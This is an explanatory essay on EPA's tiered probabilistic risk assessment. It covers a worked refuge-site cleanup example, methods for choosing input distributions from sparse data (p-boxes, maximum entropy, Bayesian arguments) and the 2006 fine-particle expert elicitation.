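EPA illustrates the whole process with an invented site, a 100-acre former federal facility that will become a wildlife refuge. A carcinogen called ChemX contaminates the soil, mostly in a 5-acre spill area. The assessment considers two future workers, a fishery biologist in the spill area and an ornithologist on the other 95 acres. Both would swallow some soil, get it on their skin and breathe in dust. The level of concern is a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million.

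In the first tier, the point estimate for the ornithologist is 66 in a million. Because this estimate is protective, EPA treats it as sufficient for a decision and drops the 95 acres from the analysis. The estimate for the biologist is 240 in a million. EPA calls this close to the level of concern and continues the analysis.

An estimate one-third below the limit is treated as conclusive, but an estimate at 2.4 times the limit is not. This makes sense if point estimates usually err on the high side, since a low result can then be trusted and a high one may only reflect cautious inputs. But in the first tier nobody yet knows how cautious the inputs are.

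At a meeting, people with an interest in the site raise concerns about the workers' health and about the habitat and jobs that a cleanup might destroy. They also question whether standard assumptions, such as 25 years in the job, fit this site. The analyst then runs a one-dimensional simulation for the biologist, which puts the point estimate at the 99th percentile. Time in the job influences the result far more than any other input, so the next step is to survey how long people stay. The 20 answers average 14 years, compared with 11.7 in the general data used before, and the longest is 44, so the new data raise the estimated risk.

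The first two columns of results below are EPA's, in chances per million. The last rescales the second to a different soil concentration.

| | First simulation | After the survey | After the survey, at the average measured concentration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 57 | 67 | 19 |
| 90th percentile | 130 | 160 | 45 |
| 95th percentile | 160 | 210 | 59 |
| 99th percentile | 240 | 320 | 90 |
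| 99.9th percentile | 390 | 530 | 149 |
| Point estimate | 240 | 310 | 87 |

The 95th percentile is about twice the level of concern, and the process ends in the second tier. The project manager and the other parties decide to replace the surface soil on the 5 acres with clean fill. EPA judges that better data on soil intake are not worth collecting.

The last column suggests that EPA investigated the wrong input. Both simulations hold the soil concentration at 8,444 mg/kg, the upper 95% confidence limit on the average, but the 15 samples from the spill area average 2,372 mg/kg. Risk is proportional to concentration, so at the measured average the 95th percentile risk falls to about 59 in a million, which largely removes the case for a cleanup.

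Using the upper limit makes sense because, with so few samples, the true average could be much higher than the measured one, and Superfund assessments routinely guard against that. But one sample, measured at 21,296, accounts for 60% of the total. The other 14 average about 1,020, which is lower than the average on the 95 acres that EPA had already set aside.

A few more samples around that one point might have shown whether removing a small patch of soil would be enough. EPA says concentration data are the easiest exposure data to obtain at the vast majority of sites. The ranking of inputs could not reveal the problem because it covered only the inputs the simulation varied. Rerunning the simulation at the lower limit, the average and the upper limit, as EPA advises for the second tier, would have revealed it.

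### When an uncertainty cannot be reduced

EPA does not consider scarce data a sufficient reason to stop at the first tier. If an input has too little data for anything but a placeholder distribution, such as a triangle, the analyst should use the placeholder and test how much it affects the result. If the effect is small, the assessment can continue. If it is large, the analyst should tell the manager, who may decide to pay for more data.

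Collecting more data may be impractical. For example, the evidence on how much soil people swallow comes from a few small studies, and a new study might be too expensive or too hard to do well enough to help. When an important uncertainty can't be reduced, EPA says it "may be necessary to exit the tiered process".

The analyst can still report the simulation after leaving the process. EPA thinks the results may help, for instance, in choosing which percentile should represent the reasonable maximum exposure. It also says the manager may give the point estimate more weight when the probabilistic result is highly uncertain.

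That last piece of advice seems odd at first, because the point estimate depends on the same poorly known input, and using a single value hides the uncertainty without reducing it. If the studies of soil intake disagree by a factor of four, a point estimate based on one of them could be wrong by the same factor.

The advice is easier to defend as a policy of caution. When a simulation can't improve on EPA's default inputs, going back to them at least treats similar sites alike and keeps an analyst from lowering the estimate with a guess. This defence requires an agreed set of cautious defaults. Without one, the point estimate is also a guess, and the manager has no more reason to trust it than to trust the distribution.

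Under EPA's rule, the manager "may" stop but doesn't have to. The rule appears in the discussion of the first tier. Nothing like it appears under the third, where EPA says that analysis should continue until the manager can make a sufficiently informed decision. Taken literally, that could keep a site with an irreducible uncertainty in the third tier forever, but EPA presumably meant the rule to apply there too.

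### Does tiering save effort?

A simulation takes little computing but a lot of staff work. Staff have to review every input distribution and may need help from outside specialists. They also have to explain the method to the community, answer comments and sometimes evaluate rival simulations that reviewers send in. If a site is plainly clean or plainly dangerous, this work would delay the decision without changing it.

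The refuge is a weaker example of the value of going beyond single numbers. Two simulations and a survey led to the same cleanup that the first point estimate had already supported. The extra work could have changed the decision, since nobody knew beforehand that the survey would raise the estimate. It also made the cleanup easier for the manager to defend.

Tiering could also let weak point estimates stand. EPA warns that people often treat a point estimate as "the answer" and have less incentive to collect better data. This could happen with the ornithologist's estimate. The survey raised the fishery biologist's point estimate by nearly 30%. If ornithologists stay in their jobs as long as fishery biologists do, their estimate would rise from 66 to about 85 in a million. That is still below the limit, but with less than half the margin, and the process has no step for checking this.

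High risk estimates generally get more scrutiny than low ones. A company facing an expensive cleanup has a strong reason to ask for a second-tier assessment when the point estimate is high, but nobody has the same financial reason to re-examine a low one. This does little harm if first-tier estimates really are cautious, but if some are not, the process will correct overestimates and leave underestimates in place.

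There is little evidence on how going beyond single numbers works out in practice. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New EPA White Paper on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a commentary from a think tank that favours stronger regulation, discusses EPA's sixteen case studies. Some of the analyses led to stricter standards, some led to looser ones, and some made no difference, so the simpler estimate is not always the safer one. But EPA gave no figures for the time or money each analysis took, as the Center complains, so nobody can say whether the useful analyses justified the time and money spent on the rest.

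EPA offers a more formal test in an appendix, which compares the cost of further analysis with the losses it could prevent. In a made-up example, cleaning up a site costs $4 million. Leaving it alone costs nothing if the risk is acceptable and $10 million if it isn't, counting both harm to people and a later cleanup. The point estimate is above the limit, so a manager who considers nothing else will spend $4 million on cleanup. Now suppose a simulation estimates a 30% chance that the risk is unacceptable. Leaving the site alone then has an expected loss of $3 million, so taking account of uncertainty saves an expected $1 million. A manager who knew the truth would clean up only when necessary, for an expected loss of $1.2 million. Perfect information would therefore be worth another $1.8 million, which is the most that any further study of the site could be worth.

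The $10 million is hard to estimate because someone has to put a price on cancers and lost habitat. EPA admits that this gets complicated when there are several goals or decision makers. The test is also circular. In EPA's flow chart, the analyst calculates the value of including uncertainty before deciding whether to run a simulation, but that calculation requires the 30%, which comes from a simulation.

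A rough trial run is the practical solution. According to EPA, an analyst who has a typical value and an upper value for each input can usually run a preliminary simulation without collecting new data. Running one for every estimate within a factor of about three of the limit, above or below, would have covered both workers at the refuge.

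## How are input distributions chosen when data are sparse or absent?

Before a simulation can run, someone has to choose a distribution for each input that varies, and the data for that choice are often thin or missing. In the appendix to the Guiding Principles, EPA goes through the possible sources roughly in this order:

1. A mechanism, meaning a known process that would give the quantity a particular shape.
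2. Measurements that represent the population at risk.
3. Surrogate data from another place, time or group, with their biases stated.
4. A rough range, filled in with a simple shape.
5. Expert judgment.

Ideally, EPA would have analysts start from a mechanistic basis for choosing a distribution. It turns to surrogate data, rough ranges and expert judgment only when representative data are missing or doubtful, and it doesn't explicitly rank them. Under a flow chart in Appendix B of EPA's Superfund guidance, *RAGS Volume 3 Part A* (2001), the analyst returns to a single health-protective value if an input lacks adequate data and isn't suited to expert judgment.

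### What a mechanism can supply

Multiplying many varying factors tends to produce a lognormal distribution, and adding them tends to produce a normal distribution. If events happen independently at a constant rate, the time between them follows an exponential distribution, with many short gaps and a few long ones. EPA gives the time between major storms as one example.

Knowing the mechanism behind a quantity usually gives an analyst the shape of its distribution but not its parameters. An analyst who knows that storms arrive at a constant rate still needs records to estimate that rate. If the event has never happened, the records set only an upper limit on the rate. For example, a century without the event rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about three per century.

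### Borrowing data from other people

In April 1998, EPA brought 21 specialists together in New York to discuss imperfect data. EPA's *Report of the Workshop on Selecting Input Distributions for Probabilistic Assessments* (1999) records their individual views and is not agency guidance. Many of the specialists wanted to replace the word "representative" with "adequate" or "useful and informative", because almost no data set represents the population at risk in every respect. They suggested asking whether the data are good enough to replace an assumption. Data that are adequate for estimating an average may not be adequate for estimating a high percentile.

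EPA considers surrogate data reasonable for inputs such as body weight, time in the shower, working hours and water intake. These inputs describe people, who are fairly similar from place to place. None of the inputs EPA lists describes the contamination at a site.

The direction of bias in surrogate data is sometimes clear. Arsenic readings taken near smelters will almost certainly overstate average exposure across the United States, though they may still be useful for a high-end estimate. When a national assessment relies on data from one state, the direction of the bias may be unclear. EPA says that correcting a suspected bias is difficult or impossible in most cases.

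Correction is easiest when the two populations differ in a known way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that children in a survey drink an average of 0.5 litres of tap water a day and adults drink 1.2 litres. If 30% of those surveyed were children, the overall average is 0.99 litres. In a neighbourhood where 60% are children, the reweighted average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.2, or 0.78 litres. An issue paper for EPA's workshop explains that the same weighting works for the share of people above a fixed intake, but not for percentiles, which Superfund managers usually need. Adjusting percentiles properly requires the raw data, and many studies publish only summaries.

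Short surveys also bias distributions by exaggerating the differences between people's long-term intakes. A food survey may cover three days for each person, while cancer risk depends on decades of intake. Average daily intake should be about the same over both periods, but the spread is wider over three days because someone who drank four litres on one hot day doesn't do so all year. Analysts can estimate the size of the exaggeration only if the survey measured some people more than once.

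The workshop's experts disagreed about whether adjustments should be cautious, and some initially wanted to err on the side of overstating risk. The group eventually recommended aiming for accuracy and leaving any extra caution to decision makers, though views still differed somewhat. That recommendation would partly address the complaint from Region 3's staff that an analyst who makes cautious assumptions can end up making the manager's choice.

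### Fitting a curve to the data

An analyst with usable data can choose a family of curves (such as the lognormal), estimate the numbers that define a particular curve in that family, and check how well it fits the data. Maximum likelihood, a common estimation method, finds the numbers that make the observed data most probable.

The analyst can also sample directly from the data instead of fitting a curve, giving each measurement the same probability. This empirical distribution keeps all the information in the data, but the simulation can't produce a value above the largest measurement unless the analyst adds a tail by judgment. The experts at EPA's workshop thought the choice between a fitted curve and an empirical distribution was usually a matter of preference.

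Bootstrapping estimates how much uncertainty a small sample leaves. In EPA's example of an imaginary wildlife refuge, 20 workers reported how long people stay in the job, with an average of 14 years and a maximum of 44. To bootstrap the average, a computer draws 20 answers at random from the original 20, putting each one back before the next draw, so some answers can turn up more than once and others not at all. The computer averages the 20 draws, repeats the process thousands of times, and uses the spread of the averages to estimate how far the true average might be from 14.

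Each answer is missing from about 36% of these resamples, so a single extreme answer like the 44 years visibly widens the spread. But no resample can contain a 50-year career if nobody in the survey had one. Bootstrapping also can't reveal that the survey reached the wrong people.

### Why passing a test proves little

A goodness-of-fit test rejects a proposed curve only if the data would be surprising had they come from that curve. With few measurements, hardly any result is surprising, so several quite different curves can pass. Passing means only that the data didn't rule the curve out, and a failure is usually more informative.

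Software makes it easy to test a long list of curves, pick the one with the best score and report that the data didn't reject it. EPA calls this statistically incorrect. The analyst chose the curve because it scored well on those data, so the same data can't independently check it. One expert at EPA's workshop worried that a strict testing requirement would discourage data collection, since a curve passes more easily with fewer data.

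The problem is worst when the analyst has only two published figures, such as a median and a 95th percentile. Two numbers define a lognormal curve, so it can match both figures exactly, but so can a gamma or Weibull curve. No data remain to test which curve fits better.

The workshop's experts agreed unanimously that the most important check is to look at the data and the curve on the same graph. An example from EPA shows how much this can reveal. It fits two curves to published percentiles of the soil that young children swallow, in milligrams a day:

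| Percentile | Published | Beta curve | Lognormal curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50th | 45 | 44 | 31 |
| 75th | 88 | 100 | 86 |
| 90th | 186 | 165 | 216 |
| 95th | 208 | 205 | 375 |
| 99th | 225 | 271 | 1,050 |

The bottom row corrects an apparent error. EPA lists 322 and 3,346 as the 99th percentiles of the two curves, but with the parameters it gives, they are the 99.9th percentiles.

Even after this correction, under the lognormal curve 1 child in 100 would swallow more than a gram of soil a day, over four times the published figure. Yet choosing a curve by mechanism would have favored the lognormal, because EPA lists rates of contact with soil and other media as examples of lognormal quantities. The beta curve fits much better, although EPA says beta distributions generally have no mechanistic basis. The beta curve also has a maximum, here 364 mg, which helps but makes sense only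 if the assessment leaves out children who eat soil deliberately.

It isn't clear that the data justified fitting a curve. The report of EPA's workshop, published two years earlier, describes data on children's soil intake as perhaps sufficient for an average but not for a distribution.

### When there is only a range

Suppose an analyst knows only that the yearly chance of some unprecedented kind of accident is between 0.1% and 10%. EPA names four simple distributions that could cover this range: uniform, triangular, log-uniform and log-triangular. In 1994, Region 3 allowed only the first two for professional judgment. A log-uniform distribution gives equal probability to ranges with the same ratio of top to bottom, so the value is as likely to be between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%. A log-triangular distribution has the straight-sided peak of a triangular one, but on a logarithmic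 scale.

If the analyst's best guess for the most likely value, or mode, is 1%, the results are:

| Shape | Mean | Median | Chance that the value is above 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 5.05% | 5.05% | 71% |
| Triangular | 3.70% | 3.33% | 55% |
| Log-uniform | 2.15% | 1.00% | 26% |
| Log-triangular | 1.53% | 1.00% | 14% |

A uniform distribution with minimum *a* and maximum *b* has a mean of (*a* + *b*)/2, and a log-uniform distribution over the same range has a mean of (*b* − *a*)/ln(*b*/*a*). The mean of a triangular distribution is the average of its minimum, mode and maximum.

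A common defence of the uniform distribution is the principle of maximum entropy, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Under this principle, the analyst chooses the most spread-out distribution that agrees with the available information, to avoid assuming more than is known. That distribution is uniform if the analyst knows only the range, and normal if the analyst knows only the mean and standard deviation.

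EPA bases its suggested placeholders partly on this principle, and recommends a triangular distribution when the analyst has a range and a mode. The triangular distribution doesn't follow from the principle, because a nearly flat curve with a slight bump at 1% has the same range and mode and is more spread out.

A more serious objection is that the answer depends on the scale. An analyst who applies the principle to the logarithm of the probability gets the log-uniform distribution, whose mean is less than half the uniform one. Both answers use the same information, and the range alone gives the analyst no basis for choosing a scale.

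Each shape also implies opinions the analyst may not hold. The uniform distribution, which looks neutral, puts 91% of the probability above 1%, a strong view for someone unsure of even the order of magnitude. The triangle does the same, although 1% is supposed to be its most likely value.

The log-uniform distribution better represents uncertainty about the order of magnitude, but it depends heavily on the lower bound, which may be little more than a guess. If the analyst lowers that bound from 0.1% to 0.001%, the log-uniform mean falls by half, to 1.09%, while the uniform mean barely changes. The log-uniform distribution cannot have a lower bound of zero.

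Under Region 3's rule, this analyst would have kept only the two highest means. This bias is reasonable for a protective agency when a higher value means more risk, but the rule would understate the risk if the quantity were the chance that a safety system works.

### Do ranges matter more than shapes?

EPA mentions "some controversy" about using these shapes without data but doesn't describe it. It says the range of a model's output generally depends more on the ranges of the inputs than on their shapes, though input shapes can strongly affect the shape of the output. The first point holds in the example, where all four distributions run from 0.1% to 10%. But their means differ by a factor of 3.3, and a decision may well depend on the mean.

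The wider the range, the more the distribution's shape affects the mean. If the maximum is twice the minimum, the uniform mean is only 4% higher than the log-uniform one. If the maximum is ten times the minimum, the uniform mean is 41% higher, and if it is a hundred times the minimum, the uniform mean is 2.3 times as high. Many of EPA's exposure inputs have fairly narrow ranges. For adult body weight, EPA suggests limits of 30 and 180 kg, so the two means would differ by about 25%. Estimates of rare disasters can span several factors of ten, in which case choosing a uniform shape over a log-uniform one would more than double the mean.

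When the bounds are doubtful, the range still matters more than the shape, so debating the shape is of little use until someone has justified the upper bound. Raising the upper bound in the example from 10% to 50% multiplies the uniform mean by about five and the log-uniform mean by 3.7, which is more than the whole gap between the four shapes.

EPA also cites experiments in which the shapes of the input distributions made little difference to the upper end of the risk distribution. Those experiments held the mean and variance of each input constant. An analyst who has only a range can't hold them constant, because the choice of shape determines both.

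Multiplying inputs makes the problem worse. Suppose a model multiplies three independent probabilities, each between 0.1% and 10%. The product is between 1 in a billion and 1 in a thousand whatever distributions are chosen for the inputs, but its mean is about 13 in 100,000 if they are uniform and about 1 in 100,000 if they are log-uniform.

EPA strongly recommends running a separate simulation for each candidate distribution, and discourages assigning made-up weights to the candidates within a single run. Separate runs show readers that the answer depends on the choice of distribution, but they cover only the distributions the analyst thought to try.

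### Probability boxes

An analyst can avoid choosing a distribution's shape by using a probability box, or p-box, a pair of cumulative curves that enclose every distribution consistent with the available information. Robert Williamson and Tom Downs introduced such bounds in 1990, along with algorithms for adding and multiplying them. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, collects ways to build p-boxes from limited information.

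If the analyst knows only that the value lies between 0.1% and 10%, the left-hand curve jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.1% and the right-hand curve at 10%, so the box between them is a rectangle. The mean could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, and the chance of a value above 3% could be anywhere from zero to 100%. The four simple shapes gave means from 1.5% to about 5%, so an analyst who tried only those would have greatly understated the uncertainty.

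Further information narrows the probability box without requiring the analyst to assume a distribution's shape. Suppose the analyst has good grounds for a median of 1%. Half the probability is then between 0.1% and 1%, and half is between 1% and 10%. The mean is lowest when each half is at the bottom of its interval, which gives (0.1% + 1%)/2, or 0.55%. It is highest when each half is at the top, which gives (1% + 10%)/2, or 5.5%. The chance of a value above 3% is at most 50%.

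A known mean also narrows the box. Suppose the mean is 2%. To put as much probability as possible at or below 1%, the analyst places a share *q* at exactly 1% and the rest at 10%. The mean requires *q* × 1% + (1 − *q*) × 10% = 2%, so *q* is 8/9. The chance that the value is above 1% is therefore at least 11%, whatever the shape of the distribution.

Ferson and colleagues point out that the maximum-entropy method starts from the same set of possible distributions as a p-box, but picks one to represent them all instead of keeping the whole set. A p-box still depends on its bounds, and Ferson and colleagues warn analysts not to understate the range, because a quantity may be able to go well beyond anything recorded so far.

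The main drawback is that the bounds can be very wide. In the model with three probabilities, the box for the product spans a factor of a million. That range may describe the evidence accurately, but it gives a risk manager very little basis for a decision.

### Does a decision need one distribution?

Bayesians treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, given what that person knows. They can object to p-boxes by arguing that a decision needs a single distribution, or at least a single mean. Suppose a precaution costs $3 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million. On average, it is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 3%. If that probability is itself uncertain, its mean must be above 3%. The precaution is therefore worth buying under the uniform and triangular distributions, but not under the log-uniform and log-triangular ones.

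The box from 0.1% to 10% doesn't determine whether the manager should buy the precaution, but the manager still has to decide. A manager who wants the lowest expected cost is acting as if the mean were above 3% when buying it, and below 3% when declining. The Bayesian would prefer that the manager state that belief openly, so that other people can challenge it.

Ferson and colleagues write that some probabilists think ordinary probability theory is general enough to handle this kind of ignorance, but many others disagree. The statistician Peter Walley, one of the critics, defined an event's lower probability by the highest price a person would pay for a bet on it. Someone who knows only that the event's probability is between 0.1% and 10% might pay up to 10 cents for a ticket that pays $100 if it happens, sell the ticket for no less than $10, and refuse to trade at any price in between. Ferson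 and colleagues don't consider this gap irrational. But a risk manager can't avoid deciding in the same way, because leaving a site alone is also a decision.

Analysts can also revise a Bayesian distribution as evidence arrives, and EPA suggests using experts' distributions in this way. Revision may not settle the argument about shape, however, because a run of years without the event is poor evidence for distinguishing a small probability from a very small one. Suppose the probability in the example is a constant yearly one, and 50 years pass without the event. The uniform mean falls from 5.05% to about 2%, and the log-uniform mean falls from 2.15% to about 0.75%, so the ratio between them grows slightly.

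The Bayesian argument shows that a decision implies some view of the mean, but not that the analyst should supply that view. In this example, the decision whether to spend $3 million would depend on which distribution shape the analyst chose, with no data to support the choice.

An analyst can avoid that choice by reporting the box and the mean at which the decision would change. If the precaution cost $50,000, the break-even probability would be 0.05%, which is below the whole box, so the manager could accept the precaution without choosing a distribution. If it cost $15 million, the break-even probability would be 15%, and the manager could reject it without choosing a distribution. At $3 million, the manager or a panel of experts would have to judge whether the mean is above 3%, but they would not have to agree on the shape of the whole distribution.

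## How has EPA used formal expert judgment?

An analyst who has a range for an input but no data for choosing a distribution within it can ask experts for one. Granger Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, defines expert elicitation as seeking "carefully reasoned judgments from experts about an uncertain quantity or process", often in the form of probability distributions. The best-known precedent is NUREG-1150, a 1990 study of severe accidents at five American nuclear plants. For that study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked panels of experts for distributions of quantities that nobody could measure directly, such as the pressure at which a containment building would fail.

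EPA's most thorough elicitation dealt with fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and come from engines, power plants and fires. According to EPA's *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2006), avoided deaths made up 85 to 95% of the dollar value of the benefits in its main analyses of the Clean Air Act and several large rules. The number of avoided deaths depended heavily on one input, the percentage by which the death rate falls when particle concentration falls by one unit. Studies that estimate this input publish confidence intervals, but these mostly reflect random error. In 2002 a National Research Council committee questioned whether such intervals were enough and recommended formal elicitation where data were limited or conflicting.

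The input is the slope of a concentration-response relation, the equivalent for polluted air of a dose-response relation for a swallowed chemical. EPA's 1997 policy excluded dose-response for human health, so the eight conditions did not formally apply to this study.

### The pilot

Industrial Economics, a consulting firm, first ran a trial with five experts and described it in *An Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (EPA, 2004). For long-term exposure, the experts' median estimates ranged from zero to 0.7% fewer deaths for each microgram per cubic metre (µg/m³) of particles removed. The average across the five was 0.33%.

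The firm also asked how likely it was that long-term exposure causes deaths at all. Two experts answered 50%, which one called "somewhat unlikely" and the other "somewhat likely". Analysts ask for numbers because people can describe the same probability in different words.

EPA used the pilot's results in the uncertainty analyses for three sets of air pollution rules, including one for off-road diesel engines. Outside reviewers were generally positive, but they wanted the experts to be able to talk to each other, and several disliked averaging the five experts' answers. EPA's science advisers were concerned that the panel was small, and Industrial Economics itself found that the interviews had felt rushed. The full study differed from the pilot on all four points.

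### How the full study worked

An elicitation question needs a definite answer. Analysts check the wording by asking whether a clairvoyant who knew every fact could answer without clarification. Industrial Economics spent 16 months on its questions and tested them on two EPA scientists who were not on the panel. For the main question, the panel had to estimate the true percentage change in yearly deaths from all causes among American adults if the average concentration of fine particles fell permanently by 1 µg/m³ across the country. The estimates had to include the effects of both long-term exposure and short peaks.

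The firm mostly asked experts for the whole answer instead of splitting the question into smaller ones and combining the answers with a formula. Splitting makes the reasoning easier to follow, but the experts must first agree on the formula, and the few studies that compare the two approaches have had mixed results. The firm did let experts separately consider the probability that the particles cause deaths at all and the possibility of a threshold, meaning a concentration below which the particles do no harm.

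To limit its own influence on the choice of experts, the firm searched 60 years of literature for the 32 most published authors and asked each to nominate ten experts. Twenty-five replied. The nominations produced nine experts, most of them epidemiologists, so EPA obtained another list from the Health Effects Institute, a research organisation. The firm invited people from that list in random order until three had accepted. The final panel had eight epidemiologists, three toxicologists and one physician. Eight of the 12 were among the 32 authors asked for nominations, though nobody could nominate themselves.

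*Peer Review of Expert Elicitation* (Mansfield and Patil, 2006) summarises comments from six outside reviewers, who all thought the study was of high quality. Two would have liked the panel to include someone sceptical of the link between particles and deaths. One also pointed out that a search of published papers can miss people who rarely publish in journals. Counting nominations measures a person's standing in the field. If a field has few prominent sceptics, we can't tell from the count whether that is because the evidence is strong or because sceptics find it hard to get published.

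Each expert received more than 150 papers and reports, along with data on American air quality and health. A one-day workshop in January 2006 included practice in giving probabilities, but only eight of the 12 attended in person for the whole day.

The main danger at this stage is overconfidence. If a well-calibrated expert gives 90% ranges for 100 quantities, about 90 of the ranges will contain the true value. Experts' ranges are often too narrow, partly because people start from a familiar figure and don't move far enough from it. The interviewers therefore planned to ask for the extremes of each distribution before the middle, although some experts found this unnatural and started with the median. The interviewers also asked experts to give evidence against their own views.

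Each interview lasted about eight hours. Roughly the first half covered biological mechanisms, possible errors in the published studies and the case for causation. The expert then gave his 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, with reasons. Software plotted the distribution as he worked and converted it into yearly deaths, so he could compare the result with deaths from smoking and other causes. Afterwards, each expert checked a written summary of his answers. The published report names the 12 experts but labels their answers only with letters, which left them free to disagree with their employers' views or their own public statements.

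In June the experts met again, saw everyone's answers without names, and could revise their own in private. Four did, and their revisions changed the average estimate of avoided deaths by only about 1%, so the meeting did not push the group towards agreement.

### What the 12 experts answered

The table gives each expert's estimate of the percentage by which deaths would fall if the average concentration were cut by 1 µg/m³ from a starting point of 12 µg/m³. The starting point matters because four experts gave different answers for cleaner and dirtier air.

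| Expert | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Probability that particles cause deaths | Doubt about causation included in the percentiles? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 99% | no |
| A | 0.29 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 95% | yes |
| I | 0.38 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 95% | no |
| B | 0.20 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 98% | no |
| C | 0.40 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 99% | yes |
| F | 0.77 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 100% | yes |
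| G | 0.70 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 70% | no |
| L | 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 99% | no |
| D | 0.35 | 0.90 | 1.4 | 95% | no |
| J | 0.15 | 0.90 | 2.0 | 99% | yes |
| H | 0 | 0.70 | 2.0 | 90% | yes |
| K | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 35% | no |

Ten of the 12 experts put the probability of causation at 90% or more. They mostly cited the agreement between different kinds of epidemiological study, reanalyses that had confirmed the main results, and animal experiments that suggested a mechanism. Expert K thought that smoking might still explain part of the association, because the studies relied on questionnaires about smoking. Expert K also thought that nobody had measured what individuals breathed.

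The experts relied mainly on two American studies that had followed groups of adults for years, and on later analyses of the same groups. The larger one, from the American Cancer Society, implied 0.6% fewer deaths per µg/m³ reduction, and the Six Cities study implied 1.3%. Nine of the 12 experts gave medians between these figures or equal to the higher one.

Several experts thought the Cancer Society figure was too low. Only 11% of the study's participants had not finished high school, compared with 30% of American adults in 1980, and the association with deaths was strongest among less educated people. Reweighting the sample to correct for this raised the estimated risk by 30 to 50%. The study also used a few monitors to represent whole metropolitan areas, which causes errors in measuring exposure that tend to hide a real effect. Published confidence intervals don't account for either problem,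 which is a good argument for asking experts.

The experts' ranges were almost always wider than those in the published studies. Industrial Economics took this as a sign that the elicitation had captured more of the uncertainty. It probably had, but the comparison doesn't show whether the ranges were wide enough.

The question about causation was the most troublesome. Experts could either include their doubts about causation in their percentiles, or give percentiles that assumed causation and state their doubts separately. The two experts with the greatest doubts, G and K, chose the second option. Their ranges are the narrowest in the table, so a reader who saw only the ranges would think G and K were the most confident on the panel.

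Expert A's answers are inconsistent. He gave a 5% chance that particles cause no deaths and said that his percentiles included this doubt, so his 5th percentile should be zero, but it is 0.29. He had originally said that his distribution assumed causation, and after the June meeting he changed this description but not the numbers. Three of the peer reviewers questioned whether the experts had understood this part of the exercise or interpreted it consistently, and A's answers suggest that their concern was justified.

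Including the experts' doubts about causation also widens their disagreement. K's median of 0.40%, multiplied by his 35% probability of a causal link, gives an expected effect of 0.14%. The same calculation for E gives 1.98%, about 14 times as much, though their medians differ by a factor of only five. The United States had roughly 2.4 million adult deaths a year at the time, so a cut of 1 µg/m³ would save about 3,400 lives a year by K's estimate and about 48,000 by E's.

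The answers also changed a lot after the pilot. At least four of the five pilot experts had put the chance of an effect above 1% at 25% or less. Two years later, eight of the 12 experts had medians of 1% or more. Industrial Economics attributed the change mainly to new research, and the experts did cite several new papers. But the panel had also changed, and nobody re-interviewed the original five to separate the two explanations. Either the first group had been overconfident or the choice of experts matters a lot, and both possibilities are reasons to be cautious about relying on a single elicitation.

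### Should analysts combine the answers?

Industrial Economics published the 12 distributions separately. It had chosen the experts to cover the range of respected opinion rather than sampling scientists at random, so combining the distributions with equal weights could give a rare view far more influence than it has in the field.

An average can also be a value that no expert believes. Expert G thought there was a 30% chance that the effect was zero and, if it was not zero, only a 5% chance that it was below 0.70%. His expected effect is 0.70%, which he thought was probably wrong. The National Research Council had made the same objection in 1994 with its example of relief workers sent to Alabama. An official who wants to compare expected lives saved with costs can still reasonably use 0.70%, but should know that it averages two quite different possibilities.

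The firm did pool the answers with equal weights to test how much each expert mattered. The pooled estimate was a little over 1%. Leaving out Expert E lowered it by 8%, leaving out Expert K raised it by 8%, and nobody else had as much influence. The firm concluded that more experts would have added little. That is probably true, but mostly because the experts had read the same papers. If the two main studies share an error, the 12 answers share it too, and leaving out one expert at a time would not reveal it.

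The main alternative to equal weights comes from the mathematician Roger Cooke, who gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, and the experts don't. Cooke's method scores each expert on two things:

- **Calibration** is the probability that an expert whose percentiles were right would do at least this badly by chance.
- **Information** is higher for narrower distributions.

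An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores, and an expert whose calibration is below a cutoff gets no weight. Suppose two experts each give 90% ranges for ten test questions. The first expert's ranges contain the true value nine times, and the second's contain it five times. In a simplified version of the calibration score, the first expert gets 0.65, because a perfectly calibrated expert would capture nine or fewer true values about 65% of the time. The second gets 0.0016. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first expert's weight is about 400 times the second's.

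Cooke's method can therefore give one or two experts nearly all the weight. On the fine-particle panel, this could have put the combined estimate anywhere between Expert K's 0.14% and Expert E's 1.98%, whereas dropping one expert from an equal-weighted average changes it by at most 8%.

Cooke and his colleagues have compared the two approaches in dozens of elicitations, and performance weights usually did better on the test questions. The decision analyst Robert Clemen objected that early comparisons used the same questions to set the weights and to judge them, which favours performance weights. When later comparisons held some questions back for testing, performance weights still tended to do better, though less clearly.

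A harder objection is that experts who do well on the test questions may not do well on the question of interest. Nobody knows the true effect of fine particles on deaths, so the test would have to use something else, such as next year's pollution readings. An epidemiologist who studies those readings might do better than a toxicologist who knows more about whether particles kill. Industrial Economics left out test questions for roughly this reason, since it doubted it could write questions equally fair to everyone on the panel.

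This was a reasonable decision, but it left no evidence of how well calibrated these 12 people were, and careful procedure is not a substitute for that evidence. A few test questions would have been useful even if the firm had never weighted the experts by their scores, because the answers could have shown whether the whole panel's ranges were too narrow.

Experts can also combine their views themselves. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on expert knowledge elicitation in food and feed safety risk assessment* (2014) covers two such methods alongside Cooke's. In the Sheffield method, a facilitator helps the group agree on one distribution. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and answer again. Industrial Economics rejected agreement as a goal because it expected the disagreements to persist and didn't want one person to dominate.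 It also cited research suggesting that discussion can make experts more overconfident.

### What EPA did with the answers

EPA used the judgments in its benefits analysis for the fine-particle standards it revised in 2006. It calculated a separate result for each expert and presented these alongside estimates taken directly from the published studies. Readers could see how the experts disagreed, but an official who wanted a single expected benefit had to decide how much weight to give each expert.

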